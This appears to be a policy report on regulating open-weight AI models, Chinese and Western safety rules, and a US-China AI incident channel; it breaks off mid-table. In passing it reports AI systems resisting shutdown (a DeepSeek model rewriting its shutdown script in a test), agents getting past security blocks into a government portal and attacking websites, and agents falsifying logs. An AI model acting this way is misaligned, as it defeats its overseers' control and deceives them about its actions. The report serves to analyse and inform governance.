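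The marginal-risk test compares the expected harm if a developer publishes a model with the expected harm if it doesn't. A model that only explains what library books already explain adds little risk, even if the subject is dangerous. The test also counts benefits to defenders, who may use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is a sensible way to judge a single release, but its result depends heavily on what the model is compared with.

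Moonshot's policy for K3.1 Pro is close to a marginal-risk test. The company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, an open-weight copy of Mythos Preview would pass, because Mythos Preview already exists, even though Anthropic offers it only to selected organisations. But an attacker without access to Mythos Preview would gain as much from the open copy as if the original had never existed. The test should therefore compare a new release with what attackers can already use and afford.

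Small increases also add up. If a regulator allows any release that raises expected harm by no more than 5% over what is already available, ten such releases in a row can raise it by 63%. Measuring every release against what was available on a fixed date avoids this. But that standard would become unreasonable after a few years, when even an ordinary model would far exceed it, so the regulator would have to update the date occasionally and explain why.

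A developer can also argue that a competitor will publish something similar next month. If so, holding back gains a month. But every developer can make this argument, including the competitor, so it is a better argument for a rule that applies to all of them than for publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a graded system, in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. Such a system requires tests of altered models, which few developers publish.

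### European and American law

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Many AI rules elsewhere don't yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). The Act, however, exempts open-source developers from certain duties, mainly providing technical documentation and appointing an EU representative. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

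ChinaTalk estimates the largest Chinese training runs at twice that threshold, so the Act probably covers several Chinese models in full. Moonshot might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because its licence requires large hosts to get separate permission, and the European Commission's guidelines don't treat a licence as open-source if some commercial users need that.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market. But it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and an order wouldn't delete the copies people already have. The order would mainly affect European hosts and businesses, which might stop offering or using the model.

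The Act does little to regulate people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps of this general kind in both the Act and its accompanying code of practice.

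US federal policy places fewer demands on open-weight developers than on closed ones. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme that gives the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House told companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the programme's tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the exemption also covers American open-weight models. Only closed US models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities are to be tested, though the government might later add an open model if that model's abilities increased sharply.

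Exempting Chinese models matters less than it seems to, since a voluntary American programme couldn't compel Moonshot to do anything and CAISI can download the weights once they are released. The exemption for American open-weight models is harder to defend, because testing an open model is most useful before release, while a government can still ask a company to fix or withdraw a closed model after a bad test result. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the light approach, arguing that formal regulation would harm the industry and be obsolete almost immediately.

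In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) describes other means Washington has used against Chinese models: bans on government purchases, defences against distillation and support for American open models. As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and makes no exception for open weights. It requires developers to publish information about a model's risks and to report critical safety incidents, with further duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. But it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times ChinaTalk's estimate for the largest Chinese runs. Even if a company like Z.ai trained a model above that threshold, the further duties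 would not apply to it, because its 2025 revenue was $105 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

Of these laws, only the EU's clearly covers today's large Chinese models, but the EU would have trouble enforcing it against the companies themselves. China can enforce its own rules against them directly.

### Where control is still possible

Authorities can still act on the businesses that most users depend on. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

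Model-sharing platforms are one such point. People have used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from thousands of text models available online, and many people who misuse a model probably download one of these instead of altering one themselves. A platform can take them down, but Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find them among so many uploads. New methods may help platforms identify them. Some can work out from the weights alone which model was derived from which, so a platform that removes one altered model could look for others derived from it. Others hide an identifying pattern in the weights, though a pattern that is hard to notice is often easier to destroy. Removal won't stop people from sharing the files privately.

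Cloud hosts matter because the largest models don't fit on ordinary computers. K3.1 Pro's weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a user needs at least ten of these chips and in practice perhaps 16. Most people would have to rent that many. The US rule of November 2026 already expects chip exporters to keep records of how data centres abroad check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. But the rule applies only above a limit equivalent to about 750 H200s, nearly 50 times what a private copy of K3.1 Pro needs, and only to companies from China and other restricted countries. It was designed to stop training, and it doesn't cover a gang in an unrestricted country that rents 16 chips to run a finished model.

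A separate rule could require hosts to identify anyone who rents enough memory to run a very large model, and to act on reports of attacks. It would also identify some legitimate customers, and it would miss anyone using a smaller model. That gap is already serious, since the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned published flaws into a working attack for $20.

Large businesses that use Chinese models are easier to regulate because they are easy to find and have reputations to protect. The US government is considering making them disclose such use on their websites, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The requirement would cover Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim is to discourage use without a ban, but it isn't clear whether the idea has much support within the administration. Disclosure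 wouldn't affect criminals, but it could help customers and insurers ask whether a company has tested its model for hijacking, a question that matters equally for American models.

The best remaining controls on biological and chemical weapons apply outside the model, because someone with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and skill. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned from Claude, Kimi or a textbook. But a customer who is refused can try a less careful supplier, so countries would need to apply the checks widely. Cyberattacks have no equivalent control, since an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

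The remaining option is stronger defence, which is also the only measure that helps against private copies already in circulation. Large banks and technology companies can pay for it. Small hospitals and local governments often run old software and have nobody monitoring their networks, so they are the most likely victims of an attacker whose model works one time in ten. Open-weight models could help them too. Few of these organisations will be invited into a programme like the one for Mythos Preview, but anyone they hire can use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which found flaws in A Security's test applications for less than a dollar each.

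## What do Chinese law and Chinese companies require for AI safety?

Foreign governments can do little to make DeepSeek or Moonshot test a model before publishing its weights. The Chinese government can do much more, but the AI rules it enforces mostly concern the content that AI services provide to the Chinese public. Chinese developers have only voluntary standards and their own policies, all recent, to address the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

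### The binding rules

China has no single AI law. Lawmakers instead add AI provisions to existing laws, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025). Experts were still drafting versions of a general law in October 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and tests AI safety.

The most important rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register the algorithm. Officials seldom explain why they reject an application, according to a research summary that MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, republished.

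The same measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content such as calls to overthrow the state. A national standard turns this into a test, which regulators use when they review applications. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers.

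Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content, with a visible mark where the content might mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Someone running a private copy of a model abroad can leave out both marks.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It raises fines and reaches further beyond China's borders, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). ComplianceHub.Wiki's *China Cybersecurity Law AI Governance 2026* explains that the wider reach is aimed at foreigners who harm China's own cybersecurity. It is not aimed at harm that Chinese models do elsewhere. A new Article 20 supports AI research and computing infrastructure and promises stronger "risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision", as translated in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*. The article gives regulators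 a basis for future rules but does not set a test that developers must pass.

Regulators have also clarified the duty to report cybersecurity incidents, which applies to infrastructure inside China, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. The duty therefore probably wouldn't cover the ARTEX attacks on foreign ministries and US companies.

| Rule | Published weights | Models used only abroad | Cyberattack, weapons, loss of control |
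|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | Only when someone builds a public service in China on them | No | Hardly |
| Content rules | As above | No | Ban some harmful answers; no test of dangerous abilities |
| Labelling | As above | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law | No specific duty | Only if they harm networks in China | General promise of supervision |

Moonshot could therefore publish Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face without first showing Chinese officials how well it could attack a company's network. The export registration that began in October 2026 is a trade procedure that does not include a safety test.

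### Standards and the bodies behind them

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the document closest to an official Chinese view of severe AI risks. It is published by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the country's internet regulator. The second edition, released in September 2025, covered open-source models and catastrophic risks in more depth than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported.

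In September 2026, the committee warned in the third edition that the most capable models could get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. The Bulgarian news site Actualno calls this the first official Chinese warning of that kind.

A company that ignores the framework faces no penalty. But voluntary documents in China can become requirements. The 2,000-question test began as a TC260 technical document in 2024 and became a national standard the next year. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may eventually apply different rules to open-weight models depending on their risk.

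TC260 has also proposed eight more detailed standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. They deal mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but also include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Another draft standard would grade AI applications by risk and could later support licensing for the higher grades, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. Because it grades applications, it may not apply to a general-purpose model until someone builds a product with the model.

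Government bodies also run tests. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that in July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety assessments that companies can register to join (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Companies that expect poor results can presumably choose not to register.

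CAICT also leads the AI Industry Alliance, through which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" with US developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which quotes him, warns against reading too much into it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which for the Communist Party includes its own political security, so a promise to make AI "safe" can partly be a promise to censor it.

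The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more technical document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025 and have since updated it to version 2.0. It resembles US developers' policies and defines red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. Concordia AI also tests Chinese and US models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

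The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, but it is a network of existing institutions with no regulatory power over companies. According to a second Carnegie Endowment study (2025), the government probably supports it mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions. In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The association is a useful platform for people who were already worried about severe risks.

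### What the companies publish

In November 2025, Chinese developers were far behind US developers in publishing safety policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight companies with the EU's code of practice and listed a risk framework for each of the five US companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had signed the international commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, in which companies promised to publish a framework by February 2025.

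Published test results were rare too. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for 3.6%, or about 31, of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released, according to Actualno. Many of the 857 were probably small models or minor versions that few US companies would test separately either, so the low percentage may exaggerate how often flagship models lack published tests.

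Chinese companies have sometimes included safety sections in their technical reports. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek added a safety evaluation in which the model scored about as well as GPT-4o. It scored better with DeepSeek's service filters, which downloaded copies lack.

Chinese companies' safety practices improved in the second half of 2026, mostly on cyberattacks. Moonshot let UK AISI and CAISI test Kimi K3 before releasing its weights, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and MiniMax promised outside reviews of M4. Moonshot also removed offensive cyber material from K3.1 Pro's training. Xiaojian Li, founder of the security company Fangcun AI, thinks this approach balances cost and effectiveness well, as quoted in Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Each of these decisions applied to a single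 model, so a company could drop any of these measures with its next release.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek went further on 3 December with a 12-page policy for all its future models. According to the fullest account, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will assess each model in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will then compare the model in each area with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones.

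| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, tests without service filters, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

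The best feature of DeepSeek's policy is that it requires separate permission to offer a model online and to publish its weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company must test open-weight candidates without the safeguards used in its online service.

About a week earlier, Concordia AI had shown that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in a staged test. The model did so 12% of the time with the service's filters on and 40% of the time with them off. To measure what an attacker could do, DeepSeek would also have to remove the model's built-in refusals.

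The tiers share a weakness with other marginal-risk tests. If Z.ai published a stronger model, a DeepSeek model in tier L2 could drop to L1 without becoming less dangerous, and DeepSeek could then publish it under the standard procedure. Only the red lines are fixed, and DeepSeek bases those on expert judgement, with no numerical limits.

DeepSeek also assesses its own models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, security, law, product and operations, and outside experts may join when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek has promised to keep its evaluators independent of the team that manages releases, and to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it chose to publish the model. It has not promised to publish the full analysis for L3 models, so outsiders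 may learn that a safety margin exists but not how large it is.

The four areas in DeepSeek's policy match the systemic risks listed in the EU's code of practice, and the policy has "Systemic Risk" in its title. So European law may have influenced it at least as much as pressure from the Chinese government. The policy's first real test will probably be V4.1-Pro, the larger model DeepSeek plans to release.

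### How US companies compare

US companies publish more, and have done so for longer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, finds that most of the policies it compares include thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection of the weights against theft, safeguards for the service, and conditions for stopping a release. DeepSeek now has its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for stopping a release. Protection against theft matters less for weights that a company plans to publish, but it would be essential if DeepSeek decided to hold a model back.

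Publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that a company will keep it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and OpenAI with strong outside testing. It also urges Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause that it weakened in version 3.0 of its policy, and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The criticism of qualitative thresholds would apply equally to DeepSeek's red lines. Both US companies had detailed policies when their models got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites in the summer of 2026.

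The US policies are still more useful to outsiders, who can check the companies against them. The institute could identify Anthropic's retreat only because Anthropic had published the earlier promise. DeepSeek had made no comparable promise until December.

### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the risks

Xi Jinping's call for "security and controllability" in July 2026 follows a long-standing formula that pairs security with development. Webster traces the formula to a 2014 speech in which Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The 2023 rules on generative AI also give the two equal weight. Officials can cite the formula to support either a release or a restriction, so it is little help in predicting what they will do.

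Some official statements are more specific. One, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), calls for humanity to keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, a US research institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, chose its quotations to show that China might cooperate. Other evidence is more mixed. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also found that most coding models were poorly guarded against misuse for cyberattacks. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology.

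Two Chinese scientists who don't decide policy have been blunter about AI's risks. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, according to MIRI's July 2026 edition.

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. He proposes grading AI risks by level and matching a response to each level, and he asks US companies to disclose more about their models. Chinese officials can't grade a model such as Mythos Preview without knowing what it can do. US companies have reason to hesitate, because details that help a government prepare for a cyberattack may also help it carry one out, and Liu's institute has ties to an intelligence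 service. The request would be easier to accept if Chinese companies disclosed as much in return.

Other Chinese experts worry more about excessive control. One, quoted in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, supports work on cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting, but warns that security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange.

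### Could Beijing stop a release?

Beijing has previously made developers wait to release AI products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after regulators approved it. This approval power covers services in China. To stop a company from publishing weights, officials could use the draft export controls once those are final, or tell the company not to publish, and few Chinese companies would refuse.

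In closed-door talks in mid-2026, Chinese officials considered options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials also discussed treating leaks of Chinese model technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

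Beijing is not publicly known to have delayed or blocked a release of weights on safety grounds. It let DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 go ahead, and Webster infers that it did not regard their risks as unacceptable. Z.ai announced the delay of GLM-5.3 as its own decision, but officials may have intervened in private.

The closest thing to an exception is the reduction in cyber abilities in autumn 2026, which Ding and Anderson link to the draft export ban. If the draft did cause it, a proposal alone was enough to change what several large companies released. But the motive may not have been safety. Charles Li of TeamT5 told them that the Chinese government increasingly regards such abilities as strategic assets. If so, it might keep a dangerous model from foreign criminals while giving it to its own hackers.

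## What have the US and Chinese governments agreed on AI, and can it work?

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and an incident channel, a standing line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI event. These measures are meant to reduce guesswork about the dangerous models each government keeps secret, because wrong guesses matter most in a crisis. Both governments announced the two measures in writing, but the widely reported understanding on military AI rests only on what US officials said after a meeting. None of these commitments is a treaty.

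### Two results from 2024

The first official talks on AI resulted from Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). They issued no joint text. In their separate summaries, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to US technology restrictions. No second round took place while Biden was president.

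In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own summary of the meeting. They gave up little by promising this, since neither had proposed giving that decision to a machine. Neither can inspect the other's command systems, but the promise is specific enough that an outsider can tell what would break it, which is not true of most later statements.

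### The September texts

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. According to CCTV, they agreed at the first meeting, in Beijing in May, that their governments should hold talks on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May opens with a broader aim, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and presents the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

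US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

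Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks gives them a schedule and two senior officials who already deal with each other. It also exposes the AI talks to disputes unrelated to safety. If the trade truce ends in January, the same two officials will have to argue about tariffs and run the AI dialogue.

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Washington summit late on 25 September, and Beijing published its own account the next day. The two governments describe almost the same arrangements under different names. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both governments say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both include a bilateral communication channel for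 incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese ministry said it would take place in November.

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI). The White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI", and Xi was still saying "artificial intelligence" two months later. The difference is harmless in conversation but could cause trouble in a written definition of an incident, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. No existing model could cause an "SI incident" in that sense. Officials drafting the definition will need to specify that both terms cover the same systems.

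The two governments had not published a definition by the time of the summit. Stan found none in the White House fact sheet, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

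Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent was more hopeful in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. This was the US side's expectation, and nobody has published a document showing that the exchange happened. Exchanging test methods would matter most for models whose weights a company is about to publish.

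### Shenzhen, 19 November

The third meeting produced the most striking claims but is the least documented. In the Chinese summary, Xi called on the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This call expresses what Xi wants but sets no rules.

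Trump told NBC the same day that he and Xi both thought it good to set some limits on AI, at least at a minimum. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes it sound as if the two leaders agreed on what the minimum was, but Trump's answer suggests they did not.

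Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

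Bessent made the most specific claim in a CNBC interview that day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An automatic gun that shoots down an incoming missile without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the second.

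"Involved" is also a weak word, because a rule that required only a person's involvement would still allow commanders to rely on a machine's recommendations. CCTV recounts a CNN report from September about a US military intelligence analyst whose chatbot misidentified the cargo of a merchant ship. The resulting report said the ship was carrying nuclear material, and US forces had begun preparing to board it when an officer checked the report and found the error. A human was involved both in passing on the mistake and in catching it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

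No written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump and Xi could have put it in writing, since they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks in Shenzhen that same day, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. The newspaper also repeated Trump's remarks about joint safeguards without disputing them, which is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't object. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

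| Commitment | Where it is recorded | How anyone would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons use, November 2024 | Both governments' summaries | Only through intelligence about command systems |
| Regular AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments' texts | A meeting that doesn't take place |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' texts | A warning that should have come and didn't |
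| AI under human control, November 2026 | Chinese summary of Xi's remarks | No stated test |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks | Nothing yet to breach |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's interview | Nobody has defined "major" or "involved" |

### Did the promised exchange take place?

Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of talks and were preparing the agenda through the trade consultation mechanism. It is not clear whether officials met that day. The wider mechanism was active that week, with Chinese and US officials holding their first farm-trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The governments might also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange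 they had promised, since the September wording doesn't specify who has to attend or how long it must last.

Reports conflict on whether the incident channel is operating. In early October CCTV quoted Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, as saying he understood that it was already running. In mid-November Reuters reported that it was not yet operational and that the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Reuters report is probably the better guide because it is more recent and draws on three people briefed on the preparations. Rudd may have been describing the direct contacts, which are better than nothing but work only if both officials can be reached.

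### How a warning would travel

A government can't warn others of an incident until someone notices it, and companies can be slow to do so. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data got around a security block and entered a government data portal. According to CCTV, OpenAI discovered this only in August, during a review, and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. A hotline could not have shortened this delay, because no official knew about the incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July even tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, as VOA notes in an article on the proposed channel.

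Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, therefore thinks both governments first need rules that make their major AI companies report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. Under California's law, companies report such incidents to a state office, which would then have to alert Washington. China's reporting requirement might not cover an incident in which a Chinese AI agent did all its damage abroad.

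Each government would then have to decide which reports to pass on. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Under Triolo's trigger, a single hacking campaign like the one that used ARTEX could produce dozens of warnings, and the people receiving them may stop reading them carefully. Under Chan's higher threshold, the first warning may come only after serious harm has occurred, such as the closure of a hospital.

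The ARTEX attacks raise another problem, since the hackers had links to China. Neither government will use the channel to report its own spies, and a US warning about Chinese spies would be an accusation. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel should work best for accidents, because both governments want to prevent them. They could plausibly also use it to discuss attacks by criminals, if each side believes the other isn't protecting those criminals.

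Someone also has to read and understand the message. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI would be an obvious US candidate. Its Chinese counterpart has no power over companies, so Beijing might have to choose a ministry instead. Permanent staff would help because political appointees get replaced. Trump replaced his national cyber director in the autumn after a series of technology outages, KJZZ reports. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly important infrastructure, should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff need a way to bypass their superiors.

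A useful first message could briefly state what was affected and when, whether the attack was continuing, which model seemed to be involved, whether the sender believed a person had directed it, and what help the sender wanted. Even this much is sensitive, because someone who reads how an agent got into a power company could learn how to get into it too. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect such information.

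An immediate reply is valuable even if the receiver knows nothing yet, because the sender then knows that someone is looking into the message. The two governments could agree in advance on a few standard replies that technical staff may send without asking permission, such as "received and investigating" or "we are seeing the same attack". They have announced no such procedure. Past experience suggests that getting a reply is the weakest part of any US-China hotline.

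### Calls that went unanswered

People who call for an AI "red telephone" have in mind the Moscow-Washington hotline, which carried written messages, not calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two capitals had taken hours. American and Soviet officials signed an agreement in Geneva in June 1963 to set up a faster link, and an encrypted telegraph line opened that August. Writing gave each side time to translate and think. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, the USS Liberty, and were not joining the fighting. This was a modest use, but the Soviet navy could see the aircraft and might otherwise have concluded that the US was entering the war.

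The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but they have not used them well. When a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

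Beijing has also refused contact openly. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry declined, and later said this was because the US had not created the proper atmosphere. The two sides restored military talks only after Biden and Xi met that November.

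None of these failures was technical. Chinese officers probably could not speak for their government before its leaders had settled on a position, and Beijing has used silence to show displeasure. An AI channel could run into both problems. It might work better if technical staff sent most of the messages and used it often, since routine exchanges are less political than a minister's call after a clash. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular drills would be an easy way to form that habit and would quickly show whether anyone was answering.

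### An attack on a hospital

Open-weight models make it harder for the channel to work. Suppose a small criminal group in a third country downloads the weights of a Chinese model, removes its refusals and rents chips from a local data centre. The group tells an agent to find organisations to extort. The agent breaks into a hospital in Ohio and shuts down its patient records and surgery schedule, so ambulances have to take emergency patients elsewhere.

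| Party | What it could know on the first day | What it could say or do |
|---|---|---|
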